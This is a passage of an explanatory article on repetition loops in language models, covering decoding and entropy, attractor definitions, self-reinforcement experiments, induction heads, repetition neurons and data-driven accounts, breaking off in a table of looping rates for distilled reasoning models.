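# Repetition loops in language models, and whether they explain fixed themes, personas and goals in long runs

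## What a repetition loop is, and what it is being compared with

A repetition loop is a failure in which a language model, a program that continues text, gets stuck writing the same word, sentence or paragraph over and over. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, so a loop tends to continue once it starts.

Long runs can also settle into fixed themes, personas or goals. In self-play, where two instances of the same model talk to each other for many turns, the conversation tends to drift toward a style and themes characteristic of that model and stay there, even if no sentence repeats. An agent, a model that works through a long task by issuing commands and reading the results, may likewise keep to one persona or course of action. People describe both this behaviour and repetition loops by saying that the model is "stuck", that it has fallen into an "attractor", or that the behaviour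 "reinforces itself". It is far from obvious that the two have the same cause, although the shared vocabulary suggests it.

### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a next-token distribution, that is, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, the decoding method, picks one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is autoregressive generation, and under it the probability of a whole text is a product of single steps:

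P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

What matters for loops is the right-hand side of each bar. Every token, once written, becomes part of the input to the steps that follow. Nothing in the procedure itself separates a token that the model generated from one that a person typed. (Chat systems add markers for whose turn it is, but the markers are tokens too.)

Suppose the text so far is "The crater lies near the southern" and only three tokens can follow: "edge" with probability 0.6, "rim" with 0.3 and "pole" with 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it picks "edge". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "pole" one time in ten. Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. At temperature t, the program raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At temperature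 0.5, it squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes "edge" more likely and the other two tokens less likely.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −p · ln p over all tokens, and its exponential gives the effective number of options:

| Setting | edge | rim | pole | Entropy | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
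| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The exponential of the average entropy per token over a longer text is its branching factor.

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for preferred outputs. The assistant still generates one token at a time, but its output expresses a recognisable character, or persona, with its own traits and manner.

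### Loops in text

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) drew wide attention to loops. It tested GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, which is small by present standards. The model continued the openings of web documents, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. A passage counted as stuck if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages were stuck, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Sampling from the unmodified distribution reduced the figure to 0.22% but made the text incoherent. As a remedy, the paper proposed nucleus sampling, which removes the improbable tail of the distribution before each token is drawn.

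In "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration", Holtzman and colleagues used "degeneration" to mean bland, incoherent or looping text. They also observed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. This self-reinforcement held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, including randomly sampled ones. They guessed that degeneration occurs because people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing is never the most probable writing. They doubted that larger models with the same training objective would fix the problem.

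Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found little looping in several instruction-tuned models, which have had post-training to follow requests. But looping was common at low temperature in the open reasoning models they tested, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

### What the word "attractor" claims

The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of states and a rule that takes each state to the next. For a model writing text, the state is the text in its context window (the text it can take as input at once), and the rule is one step of generation. In a conversation, one step can be a whole turn.

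An attractor is a state or set of states that a process tends toward from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. The starting points that lead there make up its basin. For example, a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside, and rolls back if nudged. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl can also stay still, but that position is not an attractor because a small nudge makes the marble roll away.

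Mathematicians disagree about how strictly to define an attractor. In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) observed that most authors required some form of stability, but he left this out of his own definition. It requires, roughly, only that a randomly chosen starting point has some positive chance of ending up in the set and that no smaller set would do. One of his examples is a point on a circle that every path eventually approaches, although a tiny push in one direction sends the state all the way round before it comes back. To show that a language model has an attractor in the usual sense, one must show both that many conversations end alike, which is fairly easy, and that a settled conversation recovers from a push, which takes another experiment.

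An attractor can also be a cycle, such as a two-cycle, in which the process alternates between two states forever. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each new version resembled the one from two rounds before. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a sentence about the US Senate's filibuster, it called the filibuster a "safeguard" in one round, a "protection" in the next and then a "safeguard" again. The alternation persisted when the researchers switched at random among four prompts, and when they passed the text among four different models. Each round started from the latest version alone, so direct copying from older versions cannot explain the alternation. However, the procedure always carried forward the most probable of ten candidates, which removed much of the randomness.

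An absorbing state is even stricter, because the process never leaves it. A simple example is the token that ends a text. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) states formally that if generation stops at this token, no other state can be reached afterwards.

Whether a repetition loop is absorbing, meaning that the model can never leave it, depends on the decoding method. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a model with a finite vocabulary and context window as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one, with a finite though enormous number of states. Under greedy decoding, each state always leads to the same next state, so unless the model stops first, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same sequence of states forever. This is a poor explanation of the loops people actually see, which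 start much sooner than the argument requires. The paper puts the number of possible transitions for GPT-3 at about 10⁹⁶³², while GPT-2 was looping within 200 tokens.

Under sampling, every token keeps a probability above zero, so the model can always leave a loop, though it may take a very long time. In a toy model with two tokens and a context of three, Zekri and colleagues found that the chain reached its long-run distribution after 300 steps at temperature 1, but not after a million steps at temperature 0.2. A loop under sampling is therefore at most nearly absorbing, unless the decoding method sets the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero, which may make the loop impossible to leave.

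*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026), a preprint mostly on the small model GPT-4o-mini, illustrates what a proper disturbance test involves. Kaplanski fed the model its own output for 30 steps, inserted foreign text partway through, and compared where the run ended with the end of an undisturbed twin. Because of sampling alone, two undisturbed runs with the same prompt ended in different clusters of text about 35% of the time. Insertions of up to 400 tokens raised this to about 67%, so the disturbance accounts for at most about 32 percentage points. Lasting displacement was rarer. When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs left their original cluster after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. Counting every changed ending as an escape, or ignoring the 35% baseline, therefore makes the loop seem much easier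 to move than it is.

### Three levels of convergence

In a verbatim loop, a model repeats the same text word for word. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, give an example in which a model continuing a passage about a lunar crater wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a loop as text in which, from some position T onward, every token equals the token n places later, where n is the length of the cycle. They also found that entropy fell to low values as the cycles continued.

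In a semantic loop, an idea or a step returns in different words. Pipis and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a contest problem about pairing twelve letters into six two-letter words. The model kept rederiving that each word is a sorted pair, made little progress, and eventually began repeating one statement verbatim. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes the same sequence in traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose reasoning began to circle well before exact tokens repeated. So, at least in reasoning models, a semantic loop can gradually become a verbatim one.

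A run can also keep to one theme, persona or goal while its wording keeps changing. The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90% of self-play conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to an exchange of symbols with a very small vocabulary. An agent that pursued one objective without ever repeating a command would also belong at this level.

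Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies clustered in a region that was farther from the nearest other model's region than the spread of its own replies. The pattern also held when the models weren't assigned sides, and in selected runs repeated with new random seeds. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins" because debates with many different starting points ended in the same region, although a basin usually means the set of starting points that lead to an end state, not the end state itself. When a model debated a different model, its replies moved toward that model's region, so where a model ends up depends partly on its partner.

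Anyone can confirm a verbatim loop by comparing strings. A persona can recur without any string repeating, so identifying it means comparing descriptions of the text, such as embeddings or readers' labels, and the finding is only as reliable as those descriptions.

### The question and the rival answers

We can't tell whether a settled persona is a verbatim loop on a larger scale just from how similar they look, because even identical loops can have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon got base models to produce exactly the same cycles in two ways, after ordinary prose and after a prompt that already contained the repeated phrase twice. The two conditions shared some attention heads (the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens), but each also relied on heads that had little effect or the opposite effect in the other.

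Four positions are in play:

- Loops feed on copying: as Xu and colleagues argue, the model raises the probability of whatever followed the same words earlier in the text, and every repetition adds to the effect.
- Loops come from training data and imperfect learning, whether from repetitions in the training text, as Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, maintain, or from useful next steps that the model learned too poorly to choose over an easy backward one, as Pipis and colleagues hold.
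- One feedback works at every level, so that each reply returns a slightly stronger version of the tendencies in the reply before it, and a theme or persona grows as a repeated sentence does.
- A long context works as evidence about who is speaking, and the model continues in the character that the text so far implies, which leaves less and less room for any other.

The accounts of text loops are partly compatible. Pipis and colleagues look for the cause in learning, but they also call the model's growing confidence in repeated text a catalyst, so copying could sustain a loop that poor learning started. The accounts of settled personas are harder to reconcile. If a persona settles through feedback, a trait's influence should depend on how often it has already appeared. If the context instead serves as evidence about the speaker, a passage's influence should depend on how much it reveals about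 them, and one telling line could outweigh ten that any character might have written.

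## The case that loops feed on copying

Xu and colleagues found that a model trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gives a sentence a high probability straight after that same sentence. This is surprising because consecutive repeats make up only about 0.02% of the sentences in those articles. These measurements are the core of the argument that loops feed on copying.

### What repetition does to a sentence's probability

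Xu and colleagues trained a 750-million-parameter transformer, the standard type of network behind language models, on Wikitext-103. It was about the same size as the GPT-2 Large model that Holtzman and colleagues tested. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources: Wikipedia articles outside the training set, books, and strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. Because the model wrote none of the text, the researchers could test sentences it would never have produced and avoid the small changes of wording that often interrupt natural loops.

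In the text "I love oranges. I love oranges.", the first "oranges" follows only "I love". The second follows "I love oranges. I love", so the model can copy the word from the earlier sentence. The two cases can be compared using p(n, l), the probability of the sentence's l-th token when n earlier copies of the sentence are in the context. When the sentence first appears, n is 0.

- The average token probability is the mean of p(n, l) over all the tokens in the sentence.
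- The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens for which p(n, l) is greater than p(0, l).
- The winner rate is the share of tokens for which p(n, l) is greater than p(0, l) and which are also the most probable token at their position.

The winner rate matters for greedy decoding. If every token in the sentence is a winner, greedy decoding will reproduce the sentence even if each token has a probability of only 0.3.

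After a single copy, more than 90% of tokens in each of the three sources were more probable than at the sentence's first appearance. All three measures rose with further copies and then levelled off. Sentences from Wikipedia and books started out more probable than the random strings, rose faster, and reached high values after only a few copies. Xu and colleagues also split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, and the groups with higher initial probability also ended higher.

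Greedy decoding produces probable sentences, which reinforce themselves most. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps prevent loops because sampled sentences are less probable to start with, and because a random choice can change the course of the text before the copies build up.

### Why a loop is easier to leave early

Suppose a model is repeating a 12-token sentence and gives each token probability p as long as the copy has been exact so far. It then repeats the whole sentence with probability q = p¹², and the expected number of further complete repeats is q / (1 − q).

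| Probability of each token | Probability that the whole sentence repeats | Expected further repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 0.988 | 83 |

Even if a model gives each token of a repeating sentence a probability of 0.9, sampling will usually break the sentence off before it has repeated once. At 0.999, the loop will probably go on for pages.

Self-reinforcement moves a text down this table as it repeats. Suppose each token that continues the loop has probability 0.9 during the first repeat, 0.99 during the second and 0.999 from then on. Out of 100 runs, about 72 leave the loop during the first repeat and 3 during the second. The remaining 25 go on for another 83 repeats on average, or about 1,000 tokens. So if sampling doesn't break a loop early, the loop will probably last a long time.

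Decoding settings can change these numbers a lot. If each token has probability 0.9 and a single rival has the other 0.1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the 0.9 to 0.988, and the expected number of repeats goes from 0.4 to about 6. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 0.9. This can prevent a loop that has barely started, because it removes continuations that are still improbable. But a token whose own probability is above 0.9 becomes the only candidate, so once every token in the sentence passes that mark, the chance of leaving the loop is exactly zero.

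The average token probability also makes loops look somewhat more durable than they are, because a sentence is no more likely to repeat than its least likely token is to appear. If eleven tokens have probability 0.999 and one has 0.5, the average is 0.957, but the sentence repeats with probability 0.49. If all twelve tokens had the average probability, it would repeat with probability 0.59.

### Training the effect away

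If self-reinforcement drives loops, then a model trained not to reinforce repeats should loop less. Xu and colleagues tested this with a training method they call DITTO. They built artificial examples by repeating a sentence until it filled the model's input of 1,536 tokens, then trained the model to give each copy a lower probability than the copy before. For each token in a repeat, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

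−log(1 − |p(n, l) − λ · p(n−1, l)|)

Training treats p(n−1, l), the token's probability in the previous copy, as a fixed number. The loss is zero when the new probability is exactly λ times the old one. The researchers used λ = 0.5 for open-ended text, so a token with probability 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after that. If its probability rises to 0.9 in the second copy instead, it misses the target by 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The researchers mixed these updates equally with ordinary training on Wikipedia text.

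Each model then continued Wikipedia passages for 100 tokens under greedy decoding. The table includes a rival method, unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 |
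| Unlikelihood, on tokens and whole sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.3 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

DITTO cut repeated sentences by about four-fifths, and the model's predictions of real text improved slightly. When the researchers repeated the original experiment on the retrained model, all three measures fell rapidly as the copies accumulated. The researchers changed self-reinforcement directly and loops became rarer, which is good evidence that self-reinforcement contributes to loops.

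But unlikelihood training is awkward for the copying account. It left even fewer repeated sentences than DITTO did, although, according to Xu and colleagues, it did not remove self-reinforcement: the three measures still rose with almost every copy. So a model can keep the tendency and hardly ever loop, at least over 100 tokens, presumably because it rarely gets as far as the first repeat. (Its text had other problems, since it often strayed from the topic of the passage.)

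It was also hard to teach a model to avoid only the bad kind of repetition. Ordinary prose has to repeat names and set phrases. Xu and colleagues tried a version of the loss that accepted any probability below the target. The model then dropped the probability of a repeated sentence almost to zero after a single copy, and its writing was less like human text than with the standard DITTO loss. When they trained on repeated passages of only 150 tokens, self-reinforcement gradually returned in longer texts.

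### A single repeated token is enough

Whole sentences are a special case of text that becomes more likely as it is repeated. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, looked for the smallest unit that reinforces itself this way. They used two families of larger base models, OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion), and first confirmed the effect for sentences. When they repeated "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

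The probability of random strings also approached 1 in these models, whereas Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for random strings than for real sentences. Yan and colleagues attributed the difference to larger models and far more training text. If they are right, copying gets stronger as models and their training data grow.

They then repeated only part of each sequence. They took a random string of tokens, and each time it recurred they kept some tokens and replaced the rest with new random ones. They illustrate this with real words: "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". They repeated each pattern 20 times and measured the probability of the kept tokens. Keeping even one token was enough to cause reinforcement. When they kept two adjacent tokens, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated the two,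 it rose to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. Keeping four tokens had a stronger effect than keeping two, because every earlier token helps to predict every later one.

A verbatim loop is then the extreme case, in which every token in a passage makes every later token more likely. Weaker versions of this effect should appear wherever a text reuses some of its words, even if it repeats no whole phrase.

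Yan and colleagues also suggest why models learn to do this. They counted words in 1,024-token windows across 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a window, the more likely it was to occur again. An article that has mentioned a glacier four times will probably mention it a fifth time. A model that predicts such text well must therefore raise the probability of words that have already appeared. The model makes errors when it extends this tendency to whole sentences, which people hardly ever repeat in succession.

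Copying is also useful because in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, relies partly on repeated formatting. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B multiple-choice questions with worked examples, then blanked out the questions and the wording of the options in those examples. The model was still just as likely to answer with one of the letters A to D. When they replaced the option letters or the word "Answer:" with equivalents, that likelihood dropped sharply.

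### The circuit that copies

Induction heads are the most likely mechanism by which copying sustains repetition loops. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes them as half of a two-part circuit. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter is a token.

1. An attention head in an early layer copies into each position a record of the token just before it. The second position now holds "B, after A", the third holds "C, after B", and the fourth holds "A, after C".
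2. The induction head sits in a later layer. At the fifth position the current token is B, and the head compares B with those records. The third position matches, because its token came after B.
3. The head puts most of its attention on the third position and raises the score of the token there, which is C. The model turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.
4. If the decoding method picks C, the text becomes A B C A B C. The current token is now C, and the match is the fourth position, "A, after C". The head raises A, then B, then C again, for as long as the decoding method keeps picking its candidate.

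The rule works for any A, B and C because the head matches positions within the context rather than looking up known phrases. This would explain why repeating even a random string makes the model more likely to repeat it again.

A simplified calculation gives one possible reason why ten copies of a sentence might raise the probability of another repeat more than one copy does. The weights that an attention head gives to all earlier positions add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 12-token sentence follows 200 tokens of other text, and a matching position gets 100 times the weight of any non-matching one. With one earlier copy, there is one match among 212 positions, and it receives 100/311, or 32%, of the attention. With five copies the matches together receive 66%, and with 20 they receive 83%. The share can't exceed about 90%, because each copy adds eleven non-matching positions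 for every match. It rises quickly and then levels off, much like the curves that Xu and colleagues measured, though they left open why repetition raises probability.

Copying also depends on more than the preceding token. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined induction heads in the base model Llama 2 7B on sentences that mention the same item more than once. The heads attended most strongly to the repeated item when the wording around it also matched, and they did not show this attention in the control sentences. Changing the wording should therefore weaken a loop, even if some of its words remain.

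Olsson and colleagues found that disabling induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They also found heads that complete looser patterns, in which the earlier tokens only resemble the present ones. Such heads could in principle keep an idea going in new words, which would make copying relevant to semantic loops, but nobody in this line of work has shown that they do this.

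### Interfering with the machinery

Several groups have looked for the parts of a model that sustain loops and then altered those parts. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) studied neurons, the units in the layers that process each position after attention has brought in information from earlier positions. Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four base models with roughly two to three billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the first repeat began and the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the loop continued.

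Setting these repetition neurons to zero from the start of the repeat reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% at the best settings. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem and list the other 70% as an open question. When they instead increased the neurons' activity in texts that had not looped, many began to loop. In one passage about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence and then copied text from before the intervention. This fits a copying mechanism well. But boosting randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, although fewer, so general disruption can also cause loops.

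*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports a similar experiment with features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. Switching on features linked to repetition made texts more repetitive. The effect was stronger in GPT-2 small than in the larger Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, attribute repetition directly to induction heads. By "toxicity" they mean that these heads come to dominate the output and leave the rest of the network little influence. They asked instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token a set number of times, from 2 to 512. When the requested number was high, the models wrote far too many copies and often continued until they hit the length limit.

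To find the heads responsible, they used activation patching. They ran a model once on a text with a pattern to copy and once on a corrupted version, then inserted one head's activity from the first run into the second. The more the correct token's score recovered, the more important the head. They labelled the top 2% as induction heads and defined the toxicity ratio as

τ = (total importance of the induction heads) / (total importance of all heads)

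In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, τ rose sharply while the model repeated a token and stayed fairly low on ordinary exam questions. When τ was at least 0.65, entropy also fell faster. (The paper includes a proof that entropy must collapse, but the proof assumes that entropy starts at its maximum, so the measurements are the better evidence.)

Wang and colleagues divided the heads' output by log(t + 2), where t is the number of tokens generated, rather than removing the heads. If the logarithm is natural, this leaves about 40% of the output after ten tokens and 22% after a hundred. The change stopped the runaway repetition and barely affected perplexity, which rose from 2.21 to 2.25. They claim that the model then followed requested counts accurately up to 512, but their own table shows that it stopped much too early, averaging 118.9 copies when 512 were requested.

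The other settings in that table make the theory harder to accept as it stands. With the heads' output halved, the model still ran to the length limit. Dividing the output by t is a far harsher cut, leaving only 1% after a hundred tokens, yet the model wrote 186.7 copies, more than it did with the milder logarithmic cut. If these heads alone drove the repetition, the harsher cut should have ended it sooner, so other parts of the network presumably contribute. The task also differs from a loop in the middle of an essay, because the models were told to repeat and their error was failing to stop.

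Removing the copying machinery outright is an unattractive remedy for loops because it also impairs learning from examples. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to recognise simple patterns, such as the alternation in "XHXH". Disabling three or more of the strongest induction heads, out of the model's 1,024 attention heads, reduced its recognition of patterned letter strings by 75 to 77%. Silencing repetition neurons in the last layers reduced recognition by up to 60%, but silencing those in the middle layers made the output less repetitive and reduced recognition only slightly. Loops and learning from examples evidently share a good deal of machinery, which may be why loops have been hard to train out.

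### The same loop from different machinery

The main complication comes from Mahaut and Franzon, who used three Pythia base models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Most of their results concern the middle one. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had the middle model continue each one for up to 300 tokens under greedy decoding. It looped in 82% of cases. On smaller samples, the rate was 99% for the smallest model and 83% for the largest.

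They then compared each of these natural loops with the identical loop the model produced when prompted with only the repeated phrase, written twice.

In natural loops, the model was confident from the first cycles, with high token probabilities and low entropy. In prompted loops, its confidence started low, jumped at about the second cycle, and ended up similarly high.

Mahaut and Franzon estimated how much each attention head favoured the loop's next token over the strongest alternative. Two heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 9, supported both natural and prompted loops. A head in layer 8 supported only natural loops, and one in layer 10 supported almost only prompted ones. In natural loops, most heads slightly favoured continuing the loop. In prompted loops, most heads had very little effect, a few strongly favoured continuing, and a growing number favoured the alternative.

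The loops also responded differently to nucleus sampling. Once the context held several cycles, prompted loops usually carried on with the same words even at high thresholds. Natural loops often continued to repeat, but with a different phrase. (The paper's discussion says at one point that prompted loops change their words. The reported measurements point the other way.)

Mahaut and Franzon calculated each head's contribution from its output and did not disable any heads, so they did not show that a loop would stop without a particular head. Part of the difference in confidence comes from how they built the prompts. They selected the natural prompts because the model went on to loop, so the phrase was bound to be probable there. The second prompt presented the same phrase without the passage that led to it, so nothing made its first appearance likely.

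In natural loops, the two shared heads peaked only at the second cycle, when the text contained enough repetition to copy from. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop may begin in some other way and then trigger copying. In the 70-million-parameter model, the same two heads dominated in both conditions, so the smallest models may depend more on copying.

### What copying leaves unexplained

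The induction circuit cannot start a loop by itself. When the text is only A B C, the current token, C, has not occurred before, so the induction head finds no match and has nothing to copy. Something else has to produce the second A. The head can then supply B and C, and because the first C is now followed by an A, it can supply the next A and continue the loop.

Real sentences usually end in a full stop, and a long text has many full stops, each followed by a different opening. Copying what followed earlier full stops therefore supports many different continuations and gives the model no special reason to repeat the sentence that has just ended. Copying can reproduce an old sentence only after the model has generated its opening again.

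Most of the experiments that support the copying view study repetition that had already begun or that the researchers caused. Xu and colleagues pasted in the copies, Hiraoka and Inui switched off neurons after a repeat had begun, and Wang and colleagues told their models to repeat. These studies are much better at explaining why a loop continues than why a particular text fell into one.

Copying also cannot explain why some models loop so much more than others. Any model that learns from examples in its prompt can copy, and Yan and colleagues found that larger models reinforce repeated tokens more strongly. Yet Pipis and colleagues found that, at low temperature, the reasoning models they tested looped far more than the instruction-tuned ones. An explanation of how a loop starts has to show why returning to earlier words became the most probable next step.

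## The case that loops come from training data and imperfect learning

A loop can start only if a text returns to words it has already used. One possible reason is that many words in a language are often followed by the same few words. In English, "the" often follows "of", "in", "on" and "from", so a program that chooses each word by looking only at the last one will soon return to "the". Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) built a mathematical theory of loops on this idea in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* and concluded that the language itself causes them. Later researchers attributed loops to repetition in the training text, and then to what models fail to learn from that text.

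### Words that are easy to return to

Fu and colleagues analysed a simplified model that chooses each word from the previous word alone. Let B be its table of probabilities, where Bᵢⱼ is the chance that word j follows word i. The inflow of a word is the sum of its column in this table. If "of", "in" and "on" each lead to "the" with probability 0.3, those three words alone add 0.9 to its inflow. To measure how prone such a model is to looping, Fu and colleagues defined the average repetition probability:

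R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

Here n is the size of the vocabulary, ζn is the average number of different words that can follow a word, and the sum runs over all loop lengths k. The trace, tr(B²ᵏ), adds up every word's chance of recurring after 2k steps, enough to go round a loop of k words twice. Dividing by (ζn)ᵏ accounts for the number of other paths the text could have taken. Under greedy decoding, only one word can follow each word, so ζn is 1, the terms need not shrink, and R can be infinite.

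Under certain conditions, R has an upper limit that rises with the largest inflow. A higher limit allows more looping but doesn't guarantee it, so Fu and colleagues tested the theory by merging common pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, which lowers the inflow of the second word. In a model trained on Wikipedia text, repeated snippets made up 29% of the output with merging, compared with 41% under ordinary temperature sampling tuned to a similar perplexity. Human raters noticed little difference, giving the merged version almost the same repetition score as nucleus sampling.

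The theory also extends to real language models only if the rest of the context adds small, random disturbances to the one-word table. This is a poor assumption for loops because earlier copies of a sentence change the probabilities a great deal, and always in the same direction, as Xu and colleagues showed.

### Repetition in, repetition out

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that models learn to repeat themselves from repetitive text. They measured a passage's repetition as the share of its two-word sequences that had already occurred in it. They sorted the passages in each of five text collections by this measure, cut each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding. Their output was also more than ten times as repetitive as their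 training text.

Sorting alone can't establish the cause, because repetitive passages probably differ from other passages in subject and style as well. So Li and colleagues also trained models on whole collections while hiding repeated words from the attention mechanism, a method they call repetition dropout. Each repeated sequence had a 60% chance of being hidden. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The results on Wikitext-103 were:

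| Training | Repeated two-word sequences | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.1% | 32.6% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 22.7% | 23.5 |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 2.1% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | 0.3% | – |

Hiding repeated words worked far better than hiding random ones, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting real text. The pattern was the same for legal documents and web pages.

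Li and colleagues argue that earlier remedies worked for the same reason. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that recur within a passage, which cover 8.1% of the training words, gave nearly the same result as merging all high-inflow pairs, which cover 31.1%. When they merged the same number of high-inflow pairs chosen at random, repetition increased. These results are strong evidence against inflow as the cause of repetition.

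They make the same argument about self-reinforcement, which they regard as a by-product of learning from repetitive text. This claim goes further than the experiment allows. Repetition dropout hides exactly those earlier occurrences that a model would copy from, so it also deprives the model of practice at copying. Its success is just what one would expect if loops feed on copying. What the experiment adds is an explanation of where the copying habit comes from. (Li and colleagues also got little benefit from DITTO, the training method that penalises repeated sentences. It reduced repeated four-word sequences from 32.6% to 28.3%, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported a halving.)

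Copying helps a model predict some repeated words more than others. Li and colleagues examined 300 cases of repetition in Wikipedia text. About half were grammatical, such as repeated articles and conjunctions. Another quarter came from the subject of the text, and the rest arose because English has few ways to say certain things. When the researchers hid the earlier occurrence, the model's predictions became noticeably worse only for words tied to the subject. A model can predict "of the" without having seen it earlier in the text, but it can't predict the name of a particular general that way.

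The data account may also explain why chat assistants seldom loop. Li and colleagues found that larger models in the OPT family repeated themselves less, but the improvement slowed after 6.7 billion parameters, and even the 66-billion-parameter model remained very repetitive. Fine-tuning on the right examples made a bigger difference. Before fine-tuning, 47.8% of the two-word sequences in Llama 2 7B's output were repeats. This fell to 15.1% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. It rose to 54.1% after training on instructions that the researchers made from Wikipedia text, which is about twice as repetitive as Alpaca. So learning to follow instructions doesn't cure looping unless the example answers are also fairly free of repetition.

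### Students that loop more than their teachers

Loops in reasoning models are harder to explain by repetition in the training data alone. Many small reasoning models are trained by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from text written by a larger "teacher". If the student only reproduced the patterns in that text, it would loop about as often as the teacher.

Pipis and colleagues tested this on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. The criterion needs to be this strict. When they required only ten occurrences of a ten-token sequence, one small model's looping rate rose from 30% to 84%, but nearly all the additional cases they inspected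 were harmless, such as repeated use of one algebraic expression.

All the reasoning models looped at low temperature. These are the rates under greedy decoding:

| Model | Role | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Student of QwQ-32B | 30% |
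| OpenThinker3-7B | Student of QwQ-32B | 10% |
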